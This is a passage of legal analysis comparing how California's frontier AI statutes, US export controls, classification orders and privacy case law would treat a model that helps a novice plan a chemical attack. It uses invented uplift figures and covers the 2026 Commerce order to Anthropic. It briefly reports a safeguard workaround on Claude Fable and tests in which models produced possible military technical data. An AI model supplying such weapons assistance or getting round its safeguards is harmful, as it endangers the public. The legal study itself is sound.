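Based on these cases, a developer who has never met an attacker and does not want to help one could strongly object that it would be unfair to convict them of the attacker's crime. That objection is much weaker against the AI statutes' duties to test a model or publish a safety framework. Food-safety laws similarly require factories to look for contamination, even though no one suggests that the owners want to poison people.

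The courts have also left room for legislatures to impose such duties. In *Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that legislatures wanting platforms to remove content have apparently required it by statute. Justice Jackson wrote in her *Smith & Wesson* concurrence that Congress had kept gun makers open to suits based on duties chosen by the people rather than the courts. Frontier AI laws impose duties of that kind, but breaking one would not automatically make a developer an accomplice. The Court said in *Taamneh* that even if the companies had had a duty to remove ISIS's content, their distant inaction would not have amounted to knowing and substantial assistance.

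The older law is a poor guide to how much help should count. Criminal courts can convict someone for fetching gloves because they have already found that the person wanted the crime to succeed. If a court applied the same low standard to "materially contribute" in SB 53, with no intent required, nearly any model that can teach chemistry would satisfy that part of the definition. Civil cases on "substantial assistance" are a better source because they require the help to be significant. But judges in those cases require less help when the defendant knew more about the wrongdoing, and a developer assessing its model before release doesn't know of any particular attacker. It can only estimate how many attackers there will be and how much the model will help them.

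## Export controls: controlled technology and published information

Export officials mostly classify the information itself, whereas criminal courts look mainly at what a helper knew or wanted. Officials have therefore spent decades separating dangerous know-how from general knowledge. The United States has two main sets of rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, including chemical and biological warfare agents.

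Under both, explaining something to a foreigner can count as exporting it. If an engineer in Ohio shares controlled technology with a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, that is a "deemed export" to India, but the same conversation between two Americans isn't an export. If the attacker in the running example is an American in the United States, most export rules don't apply, however much the model helps. The AI statutes, by contrast, don't depend on the user's nationality.

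### "Technology" and the part that is "required"

The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for certain related work such as repair. This definition is broad enough to include basic arithmetic, which is necessary to build a centrifuge. Most technology entries on the control list therefore cover only "required" technology, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions.

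The regulations illustrate this with a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer using techniques A, B and C can reach only 399 megahertz, but adding D and E makes 400 or more possible. Only D and E are "required", although the manufacturer uses all five.

This is narrower than a but-for test, because the product might not exist without A either. If a court read "materially contribute" in SB 53 the same way, it would ignore a model's lessons in basic chemistry and look for the answers that got the attacker past the point where untrained people fail, which in the running example would probably be the corrections. The analogy is limited because the 400 MHz threshold is the same for every manufacturer, but the point at which people fail varies from person to person. Months of elementary explanation could be decisive for a beginner and still not meet the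 "peculiarly responsible" test.

### What counts as published

Information that is "published" is not subject to the EAR, even if it would otherwise be "required" for something dangerous. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology as published when it has been made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further ...". This can happen through open libraries, public websites, conferences the interested public can attend, or subscriptions anyone can buy. Sending a manuscript to a foreign co-author or journal editor with the intention of publishing it also qualifies.

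A related exclusion covers fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish the results and have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national-security reasons. Ordinary university teaching in a listed course is also outside the EAR.

None of this depends on whether an ordinary person could find or use the information. A toxicology thesis on the open shelves of one foreign library counts as published, even though the ordinary person in SB 1047's test might never have found it. If a model explained the thesis in plain English, the explanation would probably still be the same published technology. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer would have to argue that the explanation and the thesis were "substantially similar" in form.

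*15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an official question-and-answer supplement, once treated technical handbooks that cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000 as subject to the EAR, because the price was above the cost of reproduction and distribution. The current text has no such price test, so a $15,000 handbook that anyone may buy and pass on probably counts as published, even though few lone attackers could afford it.

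The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the example of a researcher whose grant required the Department of Energy to clear a paper before publication. The paper was outside the Export Administration Regulations whether or not the department cleared it, although publishing it without clearance could bring penalties under other laws.

Such a test is easier to apply than one that measures uplift, because a company can often satisfy it by finding a published copy of the information, without recruiting novices or estimating an attacker's chance of success. But it doesn't account for what the model adds, so a published fact stays excluded from the controls even when a model supplies it to someone who would never have found it otherwise.

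### A machine tool, worked through

BIS controls machine tools above a set level of precision, partly because they can shape parts for nuclear weapons. Suppose a foreign engineer wants to know how a manufacturer's controlled tool stays accurate as it warms up.

A textbook's explanation that metal expands when heated is published information. It also applies equally to cheap machines that need no licence, so it isn't peculiarly responsible for achieving the controlled level of precision.

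An engineering journal describes a way to measure temperature at several points on a machine and correct for thermal expansion. If this method raises a machine's performance above the controlled level, it could be "required" technology. The method is still outside the EAR because anyone can subscribe to the journal.

The manufacturer's own correction values and assembly procedure bring this machine up to the controlled performance level, so they are "required" technology. They are also unpublished, so the manufacturer may need a licence to send them abroad, depending on the country. Sharing them with a hundred customers under confidentiality agreements would not count as publication, because the customers could not pass them on, but posting them on an open website would.

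That last result is odd because telling one engineer in another country may be a crime, while publishing the same information takes it outside the rules. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their secrets, which limits the problem for machine tools. That reason is less likely to stop people who want to give dangerous information away.

### Weapons end uses and support by US persons

The control list cannot cover everything useful to a weapons programme, so the EAR also have "catch-all" rules for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological end uses. Under the chemical and biological rule, exporters need a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even an unlisted one such as an ordinary laboratory refrigerator, if they know somebody will use it to design, develop, produce, stockpile or use such weapons. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from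 a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

These rules cover only items subject to the EAR, so they do not cover published information either. A separate rule forbids US persons to "support" certain weapons activities without a licence, even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. Support includes performing a contract or service that they know may assist those activities. A chemist who knowingly used public textbooks to tutor a foreign weapons programme could therefore break the rule without transferring any controlled technology.

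"May assist" is a very low standard of help, far below "expert-level assistance" or a material contribution. As with the gloves in the criminal cases, liability depends mainly on state of mind. The developer in the running example would face a serious risk under this rule only if an employee had understood the plan and kept the account open.

### "Technical data" and "public domain"

The ITAR equivalent of controlled technology is "technical data", which includes information required for the design, development, production or operation of defence articles. The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". Like the distinction between general knowledge and a specific skill in material support law, this exclusion protects basic explanations without requiring anyone to find them in public sources.

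ITAR also excludes information in the "public domain", but its exclusion is narrower than the EAR's. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that the information must have reached the public through listed channels, such as bookshops, public libraries or certain university research. Some material on a public website may therefore count as published under the EAR but not as public domain under ITAR. Since ITAR covers the warfare agents themselves and the EAR mostly cover the ingredients, pathogens and equipment, a developer could face the stricter test for a model's more dangerous answers.

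### Encryption code and gun files

A rule that requires a licence before publication is also a restraint on speech. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a controlled export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, and officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement of official permission before speaking. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

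*Junger v. Daley* (2000) lasted longer as a precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials had told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that what the code can do when run could justify regulating it, and returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were valid.

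Under *Junger*, model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because programmers can read source code but nobody learns much by reading billions of numbers. Researchers do, however, study weights and communicate about them. Unlike weights, a model's answer in plain English is easy to read and does nothing until a person acts on it.

A licence requirement can do little after publication, as the dispute over gun files shows. In 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department used ITAR to order the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times and copied them to other sites. In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, reasoning that any files posted in the meantime would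 stay online even if the government eventually won. The court did not decide the free-speech question. The government settled in 2018, and several states sued to block the settlement.

The EAR's exclusion for published information now has an exception for some gun files. According to the eCFR text, a gun file posted on the internet stays under the rules if it is "ready for insertion" into a machine that can make the weapon's frame or receiver, or the whole weapon. A published description of the same part can still be excluded. In this one case, whether the rules cover published information depends on how readily a machine can use it.

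Some drafters might want a similar exception for AI models, covering published facts that a model turns into instructions a beginner can follow. It would be much harder to apply, because whether instructions are ready to use depends on the reader, whereas a printer either accepts a file or rejects it.

### The January 2025 control on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added the weights of some advanced AI models to the control list. Entry 4E091 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule made exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries if they kept the weights in secure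 data centres.

The control exempted published weights, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes. A developer would have needed permission to send its weights to a single data centre in Brazil, for example, but not to publish them worldwide. The machine-tool example has the same oddity, but commercial reasons not to publish are weaker here because some developers release weights as a business strategy. Still, the exemption followed the general rule on published technology and spared BIS a legal challenge like Bernstein's.

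Published weights also affect whether closed models are controlled. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a threshold that would rise as developers published more powerful open models, so a company could compare its closed model with an open one to see whether the control still applied. This resembles NTIA's test of marginal risk and has the same weakness, because a closed model could stop being controlled without becoming any less dangerous.

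On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of the rule, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule eighteen months later, on 19 November 2026, and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. The entry for model weights stayed on the list until that day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

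### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before exporting either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the order as covering transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included transfers to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

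The letter gave no reasons. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. The order concerned hacking, not chemical or biological weapons, but Anthropic used the familiar baseline argument that its model added little to what anyone could already get. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard.

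Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR provision on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

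Neither fits the order well. The military-intelligence provision is about particular countries, but the order applied equally to a nurse in Canada and an officer in Beijing. The statute has a process for identifying emerging technologies, with interagency review and public notice, and the members of Congress asked whether the department had followed it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model".

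A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never received the models; they sent questions to the company's computers and got answers back. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

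The government's best reply is that access might slowly transfer the technology through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Engineers can sometimes do that, but the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as a deemed export. The analogy is persuasive for ordinary users, who distil nothing, but less so for a customer who sends millions of systematic questions.

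The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful, because the public could use the models but Anthropic had not made the weights publicly available, let alone without restrictions on sharing them.

On 26 June the department let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026)). A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. Lifting the controls did not settle that argument. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now knew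 BIS had "tools at our disposal".

### Whether a model's answer can be a controlled export

The order was aimed at the models themselves, but a narrower theory is that an individual output can be controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR arguably cover some outputs, because they define "technology" by what the information is needed for, not by who or what produced it. The Just Security article on model outputs goes further and says existing law clearly covers some outputs.

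The Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in ITAR classification, put plain questions to public models from four leading American developers, without trying to get round safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of military equipment. However, nobody checked the answers by building anything. It is hard to see how an answer that was wrong in an essential detail could be "required" for producing the item, so the tests are better evidence that models attempt such answers than that they supply working technology.

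The exclusion for published information would often protect the developer, because models repeat much public material. But a reply to one user is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked for it. According to the article, a model can also combine scattered public facts into something no source contains. In the machine-tool example, a model that worked out correction values for one engineer's machine would have produced something unpublished and possibly "required".

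The developer is the most likely exporter in such a case, since it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so showing that the user tricked the model would not automatically be a defence. This standard is much harsher than the law of aiding and abetting. The rules are also hard to comply with, because classifying a single piece of information can take an expert hours, and the developer often doesn't know the user's nationality or location. The article recommends concentrating on the most sensitive technologies and taking account of what foreign models can do. It says neither department has issued authoritative guidance.

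Suppose the attacker in the running example was a foreign student in California. The individual facts were public and mostly fall outside both sets of rules. A correction that any chemistry teacher could have given is a general principle, which is also excluded. But an answer containing unpublished detail specific to a warfare agent might be technical data. The developer could then have broken export law months before the release, without any casualties or any finding that the help was expert-level. The same answer would not have been an export if the student had been an American citizen.

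## Scattered public facts assembled by a model

In the running example, public sources contain every fact the model supplied, but none of them contains the attacker's plan. The exclusions in SB 1047 and SB 53 both depend on the word "information", which neither text defines. A court could ask whether the public could already find each fact, or whether it could already find comparable finished advice. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's exclusion, so their courts would face the same choice.

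### What a model adds to the facts

A harmless example helps separate the kinds of help a model can give. Suppose a novice wants to rebuild a 1970s motorcycle engine, and manuals, videos and forum posts cover every step. A model that looks up a bolt setting in the manual is only retrieving a fact. It does more when it selects the facts that matter and leaves out posts that are wrong or concern a different engine. It can also put the steps in order and explain the jargon. If the engine won't turn, the model can work out from the person's description that a part is in backwards, and it can adapt the next step to a garage without a hoist.

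The bolt setting is plainly information. Selection adds no new sentence to the facts, but it implies these forty are enough and the rest are safe to ignore, which may be false. The order of the steps can also be wrong. Corrections and adaptations are statements about one person's engine and garage. Patience and encouragement are not information, but a beginner might have given up without them, and neither California exclusion would cover the risk they create.

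Another part of SB 1047 supports treating a selection as information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) let developers redact trade secrets, as defined in section 3426.1 of the state's Civil Code, from published documents. That section defines a trade secret as a kind of information and lists a "compilation" as an example. The cross-reference concerns only redactions, but it shows that "information" can include an arrangement of facts in California law.

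A model's selection of facts matters most to people who can't tell a good source from a bad one. Courthouse News reported that, during the debate over SB 1047, biologist Kevin Esvelt said models still made errors that would mislead an attacker, but might become dangerous in two to five years. A model that mixes true and false claims could leave a beginner worse off than a good textbook would. Checking whether each fact is available on the web does not show how much a beginner gains from a model that reliably leaves out false claims.

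### The item-by-item reading

A developer would want the court to split the model's answers into separate facts and look for a public source for each. On this reading, if every fact has one, the exclusion covers them all and nothing in the answers counts as a risk.

SB 1047's wording suits this argument fairly well. Its exclusion refers to "sources" in the plural and does not require the public version to have a similar form. But the information had to be "reasonably" accessible to an ordinary person, who might find any one of a hundred documents with reasonable effort but be unable to find them all or know which ones to look for.

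SB 53's reference to "a source" is weak evidence that a single document must contain everything, because the Act is part of California's Business and Professions Code, which has a general rule that the singular includes the plural. The requirement of a "substantially similar form" is a bigger obstacle for the developer, because forty sentences in forty documents do not have a form much like that of a plan. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law-firm summary, leaves out the words about form and refers only to publicly accessible information. The item-by-item reading looks natural under that paraphrase, but the enacted text is narrower.

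SB 53 also uses "assistance" for the help that makes a model dangerous and "information" for what it excludes. Courts usually presume that different words in the same provision have different meanings. If so, the exclusion covers the risk from public facts but not the risk from the rest of the assistance. The model's selection and ordering of facts fall outside the exclusion even if they count as information, because no public source contains them in a similar form. The developer would have to argue that the danger came entirely from the facts, which is hard to maintain if the attacker could have found those facts without the model and would probably still have failed.

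The item-by-item reading would leave SB 53's weapons clause with very little to cover, because anyone can cut a text into pieces small enough to be public, and developers train their models largely on public text. The clause would still apply to a model that designed a new pathogen or revealed a secret, and a developer could argue that legislators were worried about exactly those cases. But according to the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the Act aims to address the capabilities reflected in the report of the governor's working group. That report, in a passage quoted by ARI, found growing evidence that models contribute to CBRN risks "for novices". Novices can gain a great deal from help in using what is already public.

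### The whole-answer reading

The alternative is to compare the model's finished output with finished public sources. The exclusion then applies if a public source, such as a website, already offers equally complete and clear instructions, but not if the public has only the scattered pieces.

This fits the purpose supporters gave for SB 1047's exclusion. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill covered "marginal risks, not bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". A cookbook is already compiled, so a model that repeats one adds little to the danger, but a model that writes one from scattered pages may add a lot. The summary is not an official document, so a court might give it little weight.

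The legislative history of SB 53 is less clear. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the exclusion as covering information in "substantially the same form as a publicly available source", which seems to call for comparing two finished texts. But legislators added the exclusion as a concession to opponents, so they presumably meant it to give developers some real protection.

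Read strictly, an exclusion for public information would apply only if the whole answer already appeared in a public source. It would then cover almost no chatbot answers, because chatbots seldom copy a page word for word. If a student asks why some pesticides are dangerous to farm workers, a model might combine two textbook chapters and an encyclopedia entry into an answer that exists nowhere else. Ordinary tutoring would therefore fall outside the exclusion, as would many search results, since search engines also select and rank information, and some now place a model's summary above the links.

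There are two good replies to this objection. First, "substantially similar" allows for differences of wording and some differences of arrangement, so a court could treat the pesticide lesson as a restatement of the chapters. Second, an answer outside the exclusion is a catastrophic risk only if it involves expert-level assistance with a weapon and a material contribution to large-scale harm, and the pesticide lesson would clearly meet neither condition. The developer would mainly lose a quick way to clear an answer, because it would have to consider how much the answer helps as well as whether a copy exists.

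A court would also have to decide how much text makes up one "answer". The attacker received hundreds of replies over several months. Many of them may closely match a web page, although the conversation as a whole matches no page. Judging each reply separately would bring back the item-by-item reading, with whole replies as the items. If the court instead judged everything the model ever told the attacker, it would include unrelated help, such as with a tax form. It seems sensible to group the replies that serve the same task, though SB 53 does not mention such a unit.

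The whole-answer reading is better for SB 53, as long as courts apply "substantially similar" broadly enough to protect ordinary teaching. The choice was less clear for SB 1047 because it didn't require the publicly available information to be in a similar form.

### How the readings change the running example

Figures make the difference between the readings clearer. Suppose the attacker had received every fact the model supplied, in random order and with nothing irrelevant among them. The chance of success might have risen from the 1% with web search to 1.4%. Organizing the facts into a plan might have raised it to 2%, and correcting the attacker's mistakes as they happened might have raised it to the full 3%.

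Under the item-by-item reading, the exclusion covers the cards and, if the court ignores selection and ordering, the plan too. Only the corrections then count, and they account for one of the model's two percentage points. If the court also accepts that each correction only restated a textbook principle, nothing counts. Under the whole-answer reading, both points count because no public source contained anything like the corrected plan.

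With ten such attackers a year, the whole-answer reading gives one extra attack every five years. Counting only the corrections gives one every ten years, and excluding the corrections as well gives none. The same model could therefore pose a material risk or no risk in law, depending on the reading. In practice, the risk can't really be divided this neatly between the kinds of help, because corrections are useless to someone who has no plan.

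### Classified compilations

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows government officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the items don't reveal individually and that meets the normal standards for classification. For example, a fuel delivery, a cancelled holiday and an order for maps may each be harmless, but together they could reveal a military operation.

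This test falls between the two readings. The pesticide lesson would not count, because combining the chapters reveals nothing beyond what they already contain. The attacker's plan would probably count, since it shows which facts belong together and in what order. A plain-English version of a difficult paper would not count, even if the beginner could have done nothing without it. The test depends on what a compilation reveals, and an explanation may reveal nothing new to someone who already understands the subject.

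The order could not apply to a chatbot's summary of library books. Officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. The order's procedure would also be hard to apply to a model before release, because the developer has to judge conversations that have not happened yet. Under the order, an official with special authority judges the information, must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

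Under Obama's order, information does not automatically lose its classification when someone leaks the same information. Under SB 53, however, a secret formula that someone has leaked to a public website seems to be publicly accessible, so a developer whose model repeats it could rely on the exclusion.

In 1979, the US government obtained a federal court order barring the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had pieced it together from public documents and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether a private compilation of public facts can be secret.

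### The mosaic argument

*CIA v. Sims* (1985) concerned a request under the Freedom of Information Act for details of MKULTRA, a Cold War research programme on brainwashing and interrogation. The U.S. Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold the names of their institutions, because a knowledgeable observer could often use those to identify the researchers. The Court quoted an earlier case, *Halperin v. CIA*, on what lawyers call the mosaic argument, that a minor piece of data can help someone put other pieces together.

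One of the Court's examples supports the view that which public sources someone selects is itself information. If the CIA revealed that it subscribed to an obscure Eastern European technical journal, the agency might lose the benefit of reading it. Anyone could obtain the journal, but a rival would still learn something from knowing the agency had chosen it.

Otherwise, the case fits AI law poorly. The U.S. Supreme Court was interpreting a statute that protects intelligence sources, and it gave "great deference" to the CIA's director because judges cannot see the whole picture. A state attorney general suing a developer could not expect the same deference. *Sims* also concerns foreign intelligence officers, who can assemble the mosaic without help. If an attacker were equally skilled, the scattered facts would already be dangerous and a model would add little by assembling them. The facts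 are much less useful to an untrained attacker until someone else assembles them.

The mosaic argument is also hard to limit. The U.S. Department of Justice described a 1982 ruling that let the Navy withhold the total amounts of prescription drugs supplied to Congress's medical office, even though the totals didn't include patients' names. The judge reasoned that someone who knew what the drugs treated could work out who was ill. An appeals court sent the case back the following year because a mere possibility of identifying patients was not enough to justify withholding the totals. A law on AI would need a similar limit, since almost any fact about chemistry might be the last one someone needs to plan an attack.

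### Practical obscurity

Privacy law is a closer comparison because it deals with how hard public facts are to gather. In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), journalists wanted the FBI's summary of one man's criminal history. They argued that he had almost no privacy interest in events already in public records. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might find and a computerised summary in one place. The government used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people get when records about them are scattered.

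The Court added that the government would not have spent money compiling the files if their contents were otherwise "freely available". One could similarly infer that the attacker spent months with the model because no plan was freely available. This inference is weaker, though, because people also use chatbots for things they could easily look up.

The idea fits SB 1047 well, because a fact in a distant courthouse is publicly accessible but perhaps not "reasonably" accessible to an ordinary person. SB 53 uses neither "reasonably" nor "ordinary person", so a court could consider obscurity only through the requirement that the public information have a similar form. That would be harder to justify for a single obscure fact than for a plan, because a fact in one foreign library can have exactly the same form as the model's answer.

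Scattered information also becomes easier to find as search improves. Someone who had to visit courthouses in 1989 might now find many of the same records online in an afternoon. An exclusion that depends on how much effort it takes to find information, as SB 1047's arguably did, would gradually cover more information.

The U.S. Supreme Court limited its decision to privacy under the Freedom of Information Act. It distinguished constitutional cases, including *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), which barred states from penalising someone for publishing a rape victim's name taken from public records. The government can therefore refuse to hand over a compilation even where it could not punish a private person for publishing the same facts. The decision gives little support to a law that would penalise a model's answers.

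### Possible redrafts

Legislators could compare the time and skill needed for a task with and without the model. SB 1047's first draft came close to this with its test of whether harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. Legislators could redraft that test as an exclusion that covers public information only if someone without relevant training could get equally far, in about the same time, using public sources. The exclusion would cover the pesticide lesson but probably not the attacker's plan. However, developers would need evidence about what people can do as well as what documents contain, and drafters would have to define relevant training. The exclusion would also largely repeat the question of material contribution, so legislators might prefer to delete it, as the EU's Code shows they could.

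Participants in the debate over SB 1047 suggested other comparisons. One participant's test would have excluded anything a human expert could obtain, leaving mainly new discoveries. That test would be easier to apply, but in SB 53 it would leave the weapons clause with almost no effect, because an expert could usually provide expert-level help. Another participant asked whether the attacker could easily have hired an unscrupulous expert at an affordable price. This is a sensible way to measure the contribution of a model that replaces a tutor, though a court would need evidence about whether such experts were available and what they charged.

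A simpler amendment would specify that the exclusion does not cover corrections or advice adapted to a user's own work. Transcripts would usually show when a model had given such help. In the example, this would settle the status of half the model's contribution but leave the plan in dispute. Removing the selection and ordering of public facts from the exclusion would settle the plan's status too, but it would also remove nearly every chatbot answer. Drafters could avoid this by borrowing the condition from the classification order, so that an arrangement would fall outside the exclusion only if it revealed a connection missing from the public sources.

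Legislators could also make a rule for a whole category. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under Supreme Court's Reporters Committee*, the Court let agencies withhold criminal-history summaries "categorically", without weighing the privacy interest each time. An AI law could similarly deny the exclusion to complete instructions for making listed weapons agents, wherever the pieces came from. Developers would know in advance which answers to test. The list would itself gather public facts that might interest an attacker, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already includes public lists of toxic chemicals and their ingredients. The rule wouldn't cover new agents until someone added them to the list, and it might not cover instructions with one step left out.

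## When the model is combined with other software or changed by others

So far in the running example, one company trained the model and the attacker used it without changing it. Now suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights, so that anyone can download and alter it. A second company fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on extra data, to make it better at chemistry, using 10^22 operations at a cost of about $10,000. A third company, the integrator, connects the fine-tuned model to a specialist program that predicts how molecules behave, so that people can question the program in plain English. The attacker, who has no scientific training, uses the combination to plan the release that injures sixty people.

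Some invented figures show how the contributions interact:

| What the attacker has | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Web search, with or without the specialist program | 1% |
| Original model | 2% |
| Original model and program | 3% |
| Fine-tuned model | 3% |
| Fine-tuned model and program | 5% |

This calculation assumes that anyone who would succeed with less help would also succeed with more. Without the original model there is nothing to fine-tune, so the chance of success falls from 5% to 1%, and four-fifths of the successes depend on the developer. Without the fine-tuning the chance falls to 3%, so two-fifths depend on the fine-tuner. The same share depends on the integrator. These shares add up to 160% because each part makes the others more useful.

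Under a but-for test, only the developer counts as a cause, because the attack would more likely than not have failed without its model. Neither the fine-tuner nor the integrator would count, although together they account for three-fifths of the successes. The developer would not count either if the fine-tuner could have started from a rival's equally good open model. If any more than trivial contribution is enough, all three companies made a material contribution. But the AI statutes put duties only on certain companies, so which company contributed often matters more than how much.

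### SB 1047's derivatives

California's SB 1047 defined "covered model derivatives" to include unmodified copies of a model, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. The original developer's duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases both extended to these derivatives.

Responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The result then counted as a new covered model, and the fine-tuner was its developer. Even so, the original developer's testing procedure had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous one. The fine-tuner in the example used 1/3,000 of the required computation, so the original developer would have remained responsible.

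The bill's wording did not quite achieve this. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. At the price implied by the bill's main thresholds, $10 million buys about 10^25 operations. Read literally, the clause covered only a narrow range of very expensive fine-tuning and excluded the $10,000 job. This was almost certainly a mistake. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech made a different mistake, reporting that derivatives needed "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

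A court could have closed the gap in two ways. The cheaply altered model was arguably a covered model itself, because its training still totalled more than 10^26 operations. It was also arguably a copy "combined with other software" once the integrator connected it to the specialist program. Whether or not a court accepted either reading, developers had to describe how they tested for the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that covered fine-tuning at any price, access to new tools and the removal of safeguards.

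The bill made some allowance for open weights. A developer had to be able to shut down only the derivatives it controlled and report only incidents involving them, which excluded copies on other people's computers. The duty to take care over safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky releases had no such limit.

### Contributing to the software or to the harm

SB 1047 also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, unless the model had made a material contribution to that software's "ability to cause or materially enable the harm". The specialist program in the example predicts molecules equally well with or without the model. If "ability" means what the program can compute, the model added nothing and the exclusion applies. But this attacker could not have used the program without the model. If "ability" includes the harm the program enables its actual users to cause,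 the model contributed a great deal.

The second reading is better because the bill referred to the software's ability to "materially enable" harm, and a program can't enable someone to cause harm if they can't operate it. The first reading would also have excused any model that operated an already powerful program.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has a simpler exclusion. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out harm caused by a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The model in the example clearly contributed, since adding it to the program raised the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%. New York and Illinois copied this exclusion along with the rest of the definition.

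The exclusion seems to have no effect. A risk is catastrophic only if the developer's activities with the model "will materially contribute" to the casualties, and it is hard to see how developing or releasing a model could materially contribute if the model itself did not.

The best argument that the exclusion adds something to the main definition is that the definition concerns the developer's contribution, while the exclusion concerns the model's. The two can differ when a developer sells a package. Suppose the developer itself had bundled the model with the specialist program, and a trained chemist used the package for an attack. The program supplied all the expertise, and the model only passed questions in and answers out, which a simple menu could have done. The developer's release of the package contributed materially to the attack, and someone could argue that the model "provided"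 the expert-level assistance because the answers came through it. The exclusion would remove the case from the definition because the model's own contribution was trivial.

On this reading, a court compares the combination to the other software alone. A developer could object that the exclusion is unnecessary even in this case, because supplying the program is not "deployment of a frontier model". That may be right. Courts prefer to give every clause some effect, but legislators sometimes add redundant clauses to reassure an industry.

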